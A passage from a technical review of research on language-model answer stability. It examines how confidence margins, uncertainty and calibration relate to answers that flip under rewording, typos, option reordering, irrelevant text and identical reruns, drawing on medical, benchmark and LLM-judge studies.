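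A flip requires a shift larger than the margin, so the flipped group excludes every question where the edit did little or helped. The average over all questions includes shifts in both directions, which largely cancel. This gap therefore doesn't show that the flipped questions were unusually sensitive to spelling.

The normal model shows how strong this selection is. If shifts have a spread of 0.8 logits and no preferred direction, they average zero over all questions. Among answers that flip, however, the average shift towards the rival is 0.77 for a margin of 0.2 and 1.38 for a margin of 1. The Qwen3 averages are about what ordinary random shifts would produce. The Gemma averages require larger shifts, but Gemma's scores are also more widely spaced. To match the models' probabilities to their accuracy, Yu and colleagues had to divide Gemma's scores by about 2 and Qwen3's by about 1. A shift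 of 3.5 may therefore be less remarkable in Gemma than in Qwen3.

The same difficulty affects a second comparison, between each edited question and a version that leaves out the misspelled words. Across all questions, the correct option had a larger lead with the misspelled words than without them, so the models still got useful information from them. On the questions that flipped, the two smaller Gemma models did better without the words. In Gemma-3-4B under heavy editing, the correct option's lead was 1.5 lower with the misspelled words than without them. This is weak evidence that the typos actively misled the model. The flipped questions were selected because the misspelled version did badly, so almost any other version would tend to look better. A fair test would choose the questions by some other rule.

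A margin alone does not show how far the log-probabilities for a particular question will shift between prompts. Liu and Chu found that their upper bound on the change in an answer's log-probability between two prompts was positively correlated with an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. Estimating the possible shift might therefore help identify the minority of narrow-margin answers that do flip, although the correlation does not show how much better this would work than using the margin alone.

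### Yes/no questions about chest X-rays

Sadanandan and Behzadan measured entropy on the original wording of a chest X-ray question, then checked whether any of about five paraphrases changed the answer. They used a version of MedGemma-4B, Google's medical model for text and images, after fine-tuning it to reduce flips from 74% of questions to 13%. On 861 questions from PadChest, a dataset they had not used for training, 114 answers flipped, and entropy predicted the flips with an AUROC of 0.823. The AUROC was 0.821 on 196 questions from MIMIC-CXR, the source of the training data. Five separately fine-tuned copies of the model averaged 0.828.

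The flips were concentrated among the least certain answers, but less so than in most of the French tests. Setting aside the least certain fifth of the PadChest answers reduced the flip rate from 12.1% to 5.7%. These rates imply that the fifth contained about 65 of roughly 104 flips, or 62%. About 38% of the answers in it flipped, so most of the uncertain answers did not change under any of their paraphrases.

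Reading the logits also avoids having to exclude replies that are hard to classify. In their earlier PSF-Med tests, Sadanandan and Behzadan classified written replies and had to exclude 3.2% to 8.7% of them, including hedges such as "possibly" and "cannot determine". The model may be least certain in those cases, so a study that excludes them could miss many near-ties.

Some rewrites in the set changed the question, as "rule out" phrasings do. Sadanandan and Behzadan therefore used three definitions of a flip:

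| Rewrites counted | Number of rewrites | Questions that flipped | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4,251 | 114 | 0.823 |
| Only those that ask the same kind of question | 3,501 | 107 | 0.827 |
| As above, without those that reverse the meaning | 3,394 | 104 | 0.826 |

They conclude that the screen does not need a filter for faulty paraphrases. But including 750 rewrites that changed the kind of question added only seven flips, even though a rewrite such as "Can you rule out X?" should usually change the correct yes/no answer. The fine-tuned model seems to have answered most of these rewrites as if the question had not changed. A model that answered them correctly would change many confident answers, and the test would count those changes as flips unless a filter removed them.

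The link also appeared in LLaVA-RAD-7B, a radiology model with a different design. After fine-tuning, the AUROC was 0.83 on 732 PadChest questions and 0.905 on 167 MIMIC-CXR questions. Before fine-tuning, it was 0.95 on PadChest, but Sadanandan and Behzadan do not treat this as stronger evidence because that version answered "yes" to 89.6% of the questions.

An invented example shows why a nearly constant model can get such a high score. Suppose a model gives 90 of 100 questions a confident "yes" that never flips. The other ten are equally close ties, and five of them flip. The margin can't predict which five, but each flipping question still ranks above the 90 confident ones and ties with the other five. The AUROC is (90 + 2.5) / 95, or 0.97. If there were 50 confident questions and 50 close ties, and five of the ties flipped, the AUROC would be (50 + 22.5) / 95, or 0.76. The margin separates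 the ties no better in the first case, but the score is higher because more easy questions rank below them. An accurate model on an easy test benefits in the same way, so AUROCs from tests of different difficulty are not directly comparable.

### Adding and reordering options

Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, added the option "None of the options is correct" to multiple-choice questions about medical images, without changing the question or removing the correct option. About 25% of the right answers from Qwen2.5-VL-72B became wrong, and about 29% of those from GPT-4.1-mini. The probability each model had assigned to its chosen letter on the original question predicted these flips with an AUROC of 0.80 for Qwen and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. Agreement among ten sampled answers, which takes more compute to measure, was a slightly worse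 predictor for Qwen (0.77) and a much worse one for GPT-4.1-mini (0.67).

Fazla and colleagues found a weaker link, with AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.63, when they replaced the correct option with the new one. The model should change its answer in that case, so this does not test flips under a meaning-preserving change. They caution that even when the new option is added instead, the signal is not reliable enough to predict individual flips.

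Text-only models show a similar pattern when the options change order. In *Maya a1*, Khan and Logesh L (2026) tested Laya, a small model that scores each option instead of generating text. They presented 951 questions in every rotation of the options, or in six random orders when there were 12 options. The answer flipped in at least one order for 25.8% of questions. The flip rate was 54% in the least confident third of questions, 16% in the middle third and 8% in the most confident third. The least confident third therefore held about 69% of the flips.

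Part of this pattern may come from the mix of languages. Just over a third of the questions were not in English. On these, Laya's accuracy was close to chance and it flipped 36.4% of the time, compared with 19.7% for English questions. If its confidence was also low on the non-English questions, pooling the languages would strengthen the link between confidence and flips, even if confidence did not predict which English questions Laya flips on.

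Laya's developers had already measured the effect of position directly. According to a note in their code, five options with identical text received logits that spread by 3.59, a difference due entirely to their positions in the list. A position effect of that size could reverse fairly wide margins.

A strong preference for one position can also make a margin misleading. Ok and colleagues give the example of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, on the question "Which type of energy does a radiator give off?". The model correctly chose A when "heat" was option A. When "heat" moved to B, C and D, the model still chose A, which was now "electrical", "solar" and "light" in turn. It gave "heat" probabilities of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32 in those three orders, so the first two were near-ties, with margins of about 0.24 logits.

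The original order may not have looked like a near-tie. Suppose that being option A adds 1.5 logits to an answer's score, and that the model prefers "heat" to its rival by 1.26 logits on content. With "heat" at A, the two effects add up to a margin of 2.76 logits, or 94% confidence against that rival. With the rival at A, the rival wins by 0.24. A tester who measured the margin only in the first order would record a confident answer that flipped.

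Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Consider, Then Choose*, measured certainty in a way that could not depend on the order of the options. They asked Qwen3-8B a separate yes/no question about each option, without listing the others, and converted the results into probabilities across the options. They then shuffled the options once for 600 classification questions with 20 options each. More than a third of answers flipped when this certainty was below 0.8. The rate was 30% for certainties between 0.8 and 0.9, about 17% from 0.9 to 0.999, and 7% at 0.999 and above.

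The ordinary confidence, which comes from the full list of options, was high throughout, averaging 93% for the least certain group and 99.5% for the most certain. Huang and colleagues take this to mean that the ordinary answer looks confident whether or not it is stable. Percentages exaggerate the point somewhat, because in log-odds the ordinary confidence rose considerably with certainty, from about 2.6 to about 5.3.

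About 24% of the questions had an order-free certainty below 0.9, and the reported flip rates imply that these questions produced roughly half of all flips. The 43% with a certainty of at least 0.999 produced about a sixth. Flips were therefore much less concentrated than in the French tests, and answers sometimes changed even when the model was nearly certain. Still, the answers tended to move among the model's favorites. In at least 90% of flips, either the old or the new answer was among the three options with the highest order-free probability. Both were among the three in 80% of flips on one dataset, but in only 43% on the other.

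### A weaker link on patient records

The weakest result comes from a small clinical study, *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues, 2026). It tested MedGemma 4B on instructions written by doctors, taken from MedAlign, a benchmark based on medical records. The model had to judge whether the patient's chart contained the information needed to carry out each instruction. Kolbeinsson and colleagues compared the model's probability margin under a base prompt with the share of three rewritten prompts that changed its answer. Answers that never changed mostly had margins close to 1, and the typical margin fell as the flip rate rose. The Spearman rank correlation between margin and stability was 0.204 (p = 0.056). Kolbeinsson and colleagues call this modest and say that certainty alone is not a reliable guide to stability.

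A correlation of 0.204 looks far weaker than an AUROC of 0.82, but the two measures use different scales. If each item either flips or stays stable, the Spearman correlation is approximately

$$\rho \approx (2A - 1)\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

where *A* is the AUROC and *p* is the share of items that flip. On PadChest, *A* was 0.823 and *p* was 0.132, which gives a correlation of 0.38. Even a perfect predictor would reach only 0.59 at that flip rate, because the margin ranks the items finely while the flip record divides them into just two groups.

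The MedAlign test was also small, with at most 100 items (about 90, judging by the p-value). At that size, a measured correlation of 0.204 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.4. That range includes the PadChest figure, so the two studies may not disagree.

The other studies can be compared on roughly the same scale. When a study reports flip rates for groups of questions, treating the questions in each group as tied gives an approximate AUROC. These values are probably a little low, because the ties discard any useful ranking within a group.

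| Study | Model | Questions | Changed versions of each | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Six models, heavy edits | 2,097 to 2,710, all first answered correctly | 1 | 0.71 to 0.85 (from groups) |
| Sadanandan and Behzadan | Fine-tuned MedGemma-4B, PadChest | 861 | About 5 | 0.82 |
| Fazla and colleagues | Two models, added option | Those first answered correctly, out of 1,680 | 1 | 0.77 and 0.80 |
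| Khan and Logesh L | Laya | 951 | 2 to 5 | 0.77 (from groups) |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, 20 options | 600 | 1 | 0.72 (from groups) |
| Kolbeinsson and colleagues | MedGemma 4B, MedAlign | At most 100 | 3 | About 0.67, if 13% flipped |

Most of the estimates fall between 0.7 and 0.85, a narrower range than the published figures suggest at first sight.

The number of rewordings explains some of the remaining variation. In the normal model with a spread of 0.8, an answer with a margin of 0.2 has a 40% chance of flipping under one rewording and a 92% chance of flipping at least once under five independent ones. With a single rewording, some near-ties are counted as stable by chance, although they are just as fragile as those that flip. This weakens the measured link between margins and flips. More rewordings reduce the role of chance, but they also make answers with wider margins more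 likely to flip at least once. At a margin of 1, the probability rises from 11% with one rewording to 43% with five. Studies with different numbers of rewordings are therefore measuring somewhat different things, even if they all use the word "flip".

The type of rewording may also matter. Each PadChest question had its own paraphrases, while the MedAlign test applied the same three rewritten prompts to every record. A shared prompt could push most answers in the same direction, as the irrelevant Wikipedia passages did in the image tests. The margin alone would then predict flips less well. Counting flips from "yes" to "no" and from "no" to "yes" separately would show whether this happened on MedAlign.

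## Repeated runs of the same question

Reading a margin from logits requires the model's scores, which companies that sell access to closed models often withhold. Testers can instead ask the same question many times and count the answers. If a model answers correctly in 13 of 20 runs, its estimated chance of a correct answer is 65%.

Even when token probabilities are available, the final answer's probability can miss uncertainty that arose earlier in the model's written reasoning. Suppose a model works through a word problem. In 60% of runs it correctly takes "half as many again as 28" to mean 42, and in 40% it halves 28 and gets 14. By the last line, the earlier text has already settled the number, so the final answer may have a probability of 99% in every run. Repeating the whole run shows the uncertainty because the model interprets the phrase afresh each time.

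How much the runs differ depends partly on the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token. At temperature 1 it draws each token at random according to the softmax probabilities, so the share of runs that give a particular one-token answer estimates that answer's softmax probability. Sampling alone can make these runs disagree. If the chance of a correct answer is 65%, exactly one of two runs will be right about 46% of the time (2 × 0.65 × 0.35).

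Twenty runs give only a rough estimate of how often a model answers a question correctly. If the true chance is 65%, the standard error is 11 percentage points, so a result of 55% or 75% would be common. The share of correct answers also doesn't show the margin between answers, since a model that is wrong in all 20 runs may have given one wrong answer 20 times or 20 different ones.

### Meaningless text before the question

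In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) used repeated runs to test how irrelevant text affects individual answers. They generated 10,000 pseudo-words, each a random string of three to eight letters, and joined them into ten passages of 10,000 tokens each. They placed a passage before each question. The passages carry no information, so they don't change the correct answer.

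The 1,690 questions came from MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions in many subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) and SimpleQA. Eight models each answered every question 20 times without a passage and twice after each passage, at temperature 1. The models answered without written reasoning, or with as little as possible if they always reason.

Zhang and colleagues calculated how much each question's chance of a correct answer changed when a passage was added. They averaged the absolute change over all questions, and separately averaged the loss over the 10% of questions with the largest losses. Both measures come out above zero even if the passages do nothing, because two sets of 20 runs rarely match exactly. To correct for this, the researchers simulated both sets from the runs without a passage, computed the same measures and subtracted the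 results. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, the average change was 4.6 points before the correction, of which noise accounted for 2.2.

The corrected results on MMLU-Pro, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Accuracy, question alone | Change in overall accuracy | Average change per question, either direction | Average loss, worst-hit 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
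| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

Grok's overall accuracy barely changed, but its worst-hit questions lost 21 points on average. Its other questions must have gained about as much in total as these lost. Overall accuracy changed more for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which gained 8.5 points on GPQA, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which lost 5.9 points on SimpleQA.

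### When the same runs measure both things

Zhang and colleagues tested whether accuracy changed more on questions where the model was uncertain. They gave each question an uncertainty score of *s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of correct answers without a passage. The score is highest, at 0.25, when the model is right half the time, and zero when it is always right or always wrong. Across the 1,690 questions, the rank correlation between this score and the squared change in accuracy was 0.66. When they measured the two quantities with separate runs, the correlation fell to 0.21.

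The fall is large because the first calculation used the same runs twice. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering each of two questions correctly, with or without the passage:

| | Right when asked alone | Uncertainty score | Right after the passage | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 19 of 20 | 0.05 | 19 of 20 | 0 points |
| Question B | 16 of 20 | 0.16 | 19 of 20 | +15 points |

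The passage had no effect on either question. An unlucky set of runs made question B look uncertain and also made the passage appear to help. Among 500 such questions, about eight would do this badly or worse by chance, and they would create a false correlation between uncertainty and change. If the uncertainty score and the starting point for the change come from separate groups of runs, bad luck in one group does not affect the other.

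Even when the uncertainty score comes from separate runs, doubtful questions show larger changes by chance, because their answers vary more from run to run. The success rates of two sets of 20 runs differ by chance by an average of about 13 points on a question with a 50% chance of success, and about 5 points on one with a 95% chance. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured each change twice, on separate runs, and multiplied the two results. If the passage has no effect, the products average zero, because the two measured changes are as likely to have opposite signs as the same sign. If the passage adds 20 points, the products average 0.04, the square of the true change.

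The corrected figure of 0.21 is probably lower than the true correlation. Dividing 20 runs into groups leaves only six or seven runs in some groups, and measurements this noisy correlate weakly even if the underlying quantities are closely related. Zhang and colleagues estimated that a perfect relationship would have produced a correlation of about 0.43. The observed value is about half that, which suggests a true correlation of about 0.5, although this adjustment is approximate.

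They also checked whether doubtful questions change more only because probabilities near 50% move more easily. A shift of 0.4 on the logit scale raises a 50% chance to 60%, but a 95% chance only to 96.6%. When they measured changes on the logit scale, the correlation was still 0.21. In simulations where every question received the same shift, the correlation stayed between −0.02 and 0.04. The passages therefore seem to have caused larger shifts on doubtful questions, which would make the near-tie pattern stronger than the simple model of random shifts predicts.

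The ProSA test had a similar weakness, because it calculated both confidence and sensitivity from the same 12 prompts. Reading margins from logits under fixed computing conditions avoids the sampling part of the problem, since the same input then gives the same margin every time.

### Which questions change, and in which direction

Uncertainty did not predict whether the passage would help or hurt. Its correlation with the direction of change was close to zero. With an estimated ceiling of 0.55 for that measurement, noise alone is unlikely to have hidden a strong link. Random shifts would produce a correlation near zero, because they can push a doubtful answer in either direction.

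Ambiguity in the question predicted neither the size nor the direction of the change in GPT-5.4's answers. Zhang and colleagues asked three other models whether each question was ambiguous or lacked necessary information, then compared the number of objections with the changes in GPT-5.4's answers. The three models raised no objections to 57.9% of the questions, and all three objected to 5.3%. The absence of a link suggests that GPT-5.4's doubt came mostly from gaps in its own knowledge or reasoning. However, the three judges used little or no reasoning, so they may have missed subtle ambiguities.

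The affected questions also differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. Noise does not explain this, because each model's changes were fairly repeatable from one half of its runs to the other. But the correlation is weak evidence that models waver on different questions. If two models wavered on the same 100 questions and the direction of each change were random, the correlation would still be about zero. The models would move in opposite directions on half of those questions.

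For each model, Zhang and colleagues listed the 10% of questions (50 of 500) that improved most. The average overlap between two models' lists, measured as the number of questions on both divided by the number on either, was 0.09. That is about eight shared questions, compared with five expected by chance. The overlap was the same for the 50 questions that worsened most. If two models wavered on the same 100 questions in random directions, they would share about 25 questions on each type of list. Which questions waver therefore depends mostly on the model, so a list of fragile questions from one model would be of little use for another.

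For a given model, different kinds of irrelevant text affected some of the same questions. Besides the pseudo-words, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 random tokens, random web pages and earlier exchanges about other questions. The changes from any two kinds of text had an average correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA. Ten tokens of pseudo-words were enough to change some answers, and these changes had a correlation of 0.59 with those from 100 tokens but only 0.08 with those from 10,000. Whether an answer changes therefore depends partly on the question and partly on the particular text.

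### Reasoning effort

Letting GPT-5.4 reason before answering sharply reduced these changes. Most of the benefit came from going from no reasoning to low effort. Going from medium to high effort did not reduce the losses among the worst-hit questions. At high effort, calculation errors largely disappeared, but GPT-5.4 still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

Zhang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they prompted GPT-4.1, which has no built-in reasoning mode, to work step by step. On MMLU-Pro, the average change per question fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points, and the average loss among the questions that lost the most fell from 19.7 to 6.4. On SimpleQA, this loss fell only from 11.8 to 7.6, perhaps because thinking for longer does not supply a missing fact.

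Reasoning also made the models more accurate. GPT-5.4 scored 81.2% on MMLU-Pro without reasoning and 87.9% at low effort. Some of the added stability may therefore come from having fewer doubtful questions, rather than from more stable answers to the doubtful ones that remain. Comparing questions with the same starting uncertainty at different effort levels would help separate the two effects.

Higher accuracy does not always bring stability. After further training to follow instructions, Gemma-4-12B scored 78.5% on MMLU, up from 58.5%, but the loss among its worst-hit questions rose from 24.5 to 40.7 points. For these results, Zhang and colleagues read the probability of the correct option directly. The loss may have grown because the training pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1, so each flip would change the correct option's probability by more, even if the number of flips stayed the same.

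### Verdicts that change on a rerun

Developers often use a language model to judge which of two answers to a prompt is better. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) ran the same judge on the same pairs of answers several times. The answers came from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, which responded to 500 coding and mathematics prompts from the Arena-Hard benchmark. The judge was a fixed version of GPT-4.1 at temperature zero.

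The judge compared each pair of answers in both orders, each time giving one of five verdicts that ranged from a strong preference for one model to a strong preference for the other. Yorke scored these from −2 to 2 and averaged the two orders. A positive average is a win for GPT-4.1 mini, a negative one is a loss and zero is a tie. The margin is the absolute value of this average, so it runs from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.5. It is based on the judge's verdicts and is not a gap between probabilities.

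Three identical runs gave overall scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100. Between any two of them, however, an average of 21.2% of prompts changed between win, loss and tie. Yorke took each prompt's margin from one run and counted changes between the other runs:

| Margin on the verdict scale | Outcomes that changed on an unchanged rerun |
|---|---|
| 0 | 43.4% |
| 0.5 | 33.8% |
| 1 | 17.6% |
| 1.5 | 4.3% |
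| 2 | 5.5% |

Measuring the margin in a separate run avoids the same kind of error as in the irrelevant-text study. Suppose a prompt usually scores 0.5 but scores zero in the first run. If that run supplied both the margin and the starting point for counting changes, the prompt would count as a tie and also as a change when the second run returned to 0.5. A margin from one run is still noisy, so the true difference between close and clear verdicts may be larger than in the table.

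The scale explains some of the pattern. A tie becomes a win or a loss if the score moves half a point in either direction, whereas a score of 0.5 becomes a tie only if it moves half a point in one direction. Most changes were into or out of a tie, and only 2.0% of prompts switched from one winner to the other. But about one in 20 verdicts at the widest margins still changed, so a clear preference in one run does not guarantee the same outcome in the next. Yorke notes that the reruns cannot show whether the close prompts are hard to judge or the judge is unstable on them.

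Judges differ greatly in how often their verdicts change when the same question is rerun. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero, and between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed. For the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate was about 5% overall and about 40% among items on which its verdict ever changed. Yorke's separate margin is better evidence than the 40% figure that flips concentrate on close calls, because the selection guarantees part of that figure. An item joins the group only if its ten verdicts are not all the same, and a single odd verdict makes nine of the 45 pairs of runs disagree, or 20%.

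### Why identical inputs give different answers

Temperature zero removes deliberate randomness, but the computer still rounds its numbers, and the result depends on the order in which it adds them. For example, a machine that keeps four significant digits can get two different totals for 1000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1000 + 0.4, it rounds 1000.4 to 1000, and adding the second 0.4 gives 1000 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, the total is 1000.8, which it rounds to 1001.

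Companies that serve a model to many users process requests in batches. The size and shape of a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and therefore the rounding errors, so the same question may produce slightly different logits at busy and quiet times. Storing numbers with fewer digits makes these errors larger. Ayyagari lists other possible causes, including differences between machines and, in models that send each token to one of several sub-networks, routing that depends on the other requests. The reruns measured only the combined effect of these causes.

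*Same Text, Different Prediction* isolates some causes of variation between runs in text classifiers, which choose a label rather than generate text. Repeating a computation under identical conditions reproduced every logit exactly, so the variation came from changes in the conditions. At full precision, changing only the batch shape flipped no labels in 226,104 comparisons and moved probabilities by less than 0.00001. In bf16, a format that stores fewer digits, the same change moved one prediction's probability by up to 56.7 percentage points.

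In a further test on held-out data, recomputing the 22% of predictions with the narrowest margins caught all 44 flips, as expected from the 2*e* guarantee when rounding errors are small. A movement of 56.7 points could overturn a confident answer, so recomputing only narrow-margin predictions works only as long as movements of that size are rare. Classifiers that add up a score for every token were the most exposed, because their errors can accumulate as the text gets longer.

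A small rounding difference between runs has more chances to change a long text than a short one, because the model chooses a token at each step and some of these choices are near-ties, such as "so" against "therefore". If rounding had a 0.1% chance of changing any given token, a one-token answer would change once in 1,000 runs, but 39% of 500-token arguments would change somewhere. Every token after the change depends on the altered text, which may lead to a different conclusion. A near-tie between two words in the middle of the reasoning can therefore flip the final answer on a rerun, even if the model gives the new answer a probability close to 1.

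Yorke's results fit this account. The four versions of the judge that reasoned before giving a verdict changed 17.7% to 21.2% of outcomes on a rerun, compared with 2.0% to 7.0% for the four that gave only the verdict. Some of the verdict-only versions also dropped other instructions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. Under the standard criteria, the verdict-only judge also called ties on 43.5% of prompts, compared with 18.5% for the judge that reasoned first, and calling more ties can make a judge more repeatable without making it more useful.

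Reasoning made Yorke's judge less consistent across reruns, although it made answers less sensitive to irrelevant text. The difference may come from the tasks. Most benchmark questions have one correct answer, and careful reasoning leads more runs to it. When a judge compares two answers of similar quality, there may be no clear winner, so different lines of argument can reasonably lead to different verdicts. The measures also differ, because Zhang and colleagues subtracted ordinary variation between runs, while the rate at which verdicts change between reruns measures only that variation.

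### The floor that paraphrase flips must exceed

If some answers change when the same question is run again, a flip after rewording does not show that the wording caused it. Only flips beyond the number that change on a rerun are evidence that the wording matters. Suppose a hosted model answers 1,000 questions once in their original form and once as paraphrases, and 70 answers differ. If rerunning the original questions changes 50 answers, the paraphrases added only about 20 flips, and the tester still wouldn't know which of the 70 those were.

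Yorke made this subtraction for changes to the judge's instructions. Each changed version has its own rerun rate, so the floor is the average of the rates for the two versions compared:

| Change to the instructions | Outcomes that changed | Rerun floor | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a sentence describing the task as coding assistance | 23.3% | 19.5% | 3.8 points |
| Put accuracy first among the criteria | 26.9% | 20.2% | 6.7 points |
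| Give only the verdict, without reasoning | 41.6% | 13.4% | 28.2 points |

About three quarters of the changes under the accuracy-first criteria would probably have happened even if the prompt had stayed the same. The added coding description was true of the coding prompts but false of the mathematics prompts, so it came close to preserving the meaning of only the coding prompts. On those, 20.7% of outcomes changed, 2.2 points more than when the same prompt was rerun. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from −0.4 to 5.0 points, so the description may have had no effect.

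The excess can depend heavily on which judge's rerun rate is used as the floor. For the verdict-only instructions, it is 20.5 points over the default judge's rate and 36.0 points over the verdict-only judge's own rate. An excess can also appear because one version is more consistent than the other, even if both lean the same way on every prompt.

Changing the instructions altered verdicts at wider margins than rerunning the same question did. Averaged over all seven changed versions, the share of verdicts that changed exceeded the share under reruns by 18.8 percentage points for ties, 23.4 at a margin of 1, where the difference peaked, and 7.6 and 10.3 at the two widest margins. The difference has less room to grow for close verdicts because reruns alone already change so many of them. The averages probably overstate the effect of a simple rewording, since they include the four verdict-only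 versions, which turned many wins into ties.

The floor affects some of the earlier flip rates more than others. Testers who read logits from a model on their own machines can hold the computing conditions fixed, which brings the floor close to zero. The rates that Faghih and colleagues reported for GPT-4.1 came from a hosted model and include any rerun flips. With eight paraphrases per question, an independent 2% chance of a rerun flip on each would produce GPT-4.1's conflict rate of about 15% on school-level word problems. Rerun flips tend to fall on the same few questions, so they probably account for much less of that rate, but measuring their share would require reruns.

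### Accuracy on one try and on every try

Requiring a model to be right every time shows the effects of both rewording and rerunning a question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts are grouped in families of four, made up of a seed prompt and three close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but their average was 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and across a family. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this measure, at 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

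A drop in score when a model must answer correctly on every repeat does not by itself show how its errors arise. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each try would get four in a row right 89% of the time and 16 in a row only 61% of the time. If the errors always fell on the same 3% of prompts, repeating the prompts would not lower the score.

Models were also more likely to fail on these prompts than on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong in at least one of four tries. The variants changed the objects or layout as well as the wording, as Faisal notes, so a model may fail on a variant because it is a slightly harder problem. Such a failure would lower the consistency score but would not be an answer flip. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped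 much less with visual perception than with text.

*EarthRecord* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that study changes in land from satellite images, makes it possible to see whether errors cluster. Each model answered the same 226 questions three times. The counts below come from the benchmark, and the last column shows how many questions would have had mixed results if every question had been equally hard for the model:

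| Model | Right on a single try | Right all three times | Mixed results | Wrong all three times | Mixed results if all questions were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.8% | 193 | 13 | 20 | 67 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 62.1% | 93 | 83 | 50 | 160 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 40.4% | 42 | 100 | 84 | 163 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 31.1% | 44 | 53 | 129 | 145 |

All four models had mixed results, right on some tries and wrong on others, on far fewer questions than they would if every question were equally difficult. Claude Opus 5.5 had mixed results on only 13 questions, and most of its errors were on questions it got wrong every time. GPT-6 Luna was more accurate than Qwen 3.7 Flash on a single try, but it had nearly twice as many mixed results and was right all three times on slightly fewer questions. Accuracy on a single try therefore doesn't show how many questions a model gets consistently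 right or wrong.

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) applies the same sorting to rewordings on six benchmarks. A question is "reliable" if the model answers every formulation correctly, "absent" if it answers none correctly and "brittle" if the results are mixed. The typical question had seven to ten formulations, so even a small chance of the answer changing between runs could move a question from reliable to brittle. Asking the original question the same number of times would show how many questions are brittle without any rewording.

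## Calibration and answer stability

A model can give the same wrong answer to every wording of a question, so a stable answer is not always correct. Confidence can help predict both stability and correctness, but what it implies about correctness depends on the model's calibration, and what it implies about stability depends on how much rewording shifts the answer probabilities.

### How to measure calibration

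A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. A single answer is either right or wrong, so testers sort many answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

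$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b|$$

Here *n* is the number of answers in bin *b* and *N* is the total. An invented test of 100 questions might give:

| Confidence range | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 20 | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 2 points |
| 70–90% | 30 | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 3 points |
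| 90–100% | 50 | 96% | 90% | 6 points | 3 points |

The ECE is 8 points, and the model is overconfident in every bin.

Early tests of language models found much larger calibration errors on hard questions. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, tested UnifiedQA, a version of Google's T5 model trained further on question answering. Its ECE, computed over all the options rather than only the chosen one, was 9.5 points on one group of multiple-choice benchmarks and 22.2 points on a harder group. Most of its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. In one example, a model completing "Oxygen and sugar are the products of" gave "respiration" a probability of 1.00 and the correct answer, "photosynthesis", 0.00.

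A low ECE does not show that confidence is useful for individual answers. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer. Its ECE is zero, but its confidence can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. They also point out that calibration depends on the set of questions. A model with an ECE of zero on a whole benchmark can be badly overconfident on one topic within it.

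### Being right and surviving a rewording

Suppose a calibrated model answers a two-option question with a margin of 1 logit, which is 73% confidence. The answer has a 73% chance of being right, but its chance of staying the same after a rewording depends on the spread of the shifts, which calibration does not determine. In the normal model, that chance is 89% if the spread is 0.8 logits and 60% if the spread is 4.

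Both right and wrong answers can therefore be stable or unstable. The examples below are invented, but the counts come from the French spelling tests by Yu and colleagues and show what happened to each model's 3,360 answers after heavy editing.

| Original answer | Example | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, unchanged | Largest planet: "Jupiter", 97% confidence | 1,919 (57%) | 2,631 (78%) |
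| Right, flipped | Shortest day: "Jupiter", 49% | 178 (5%) | 79 (2%) |
| Wrong, unchanged | Hottest planet: "Mercury", 95% (it is Venus) | 1,054 (31%) | 578 (17%) |
| Wrong, flipped | Shortest day, reworded: "Saturn", 50% | 209 (6%) | 72 (2%) |

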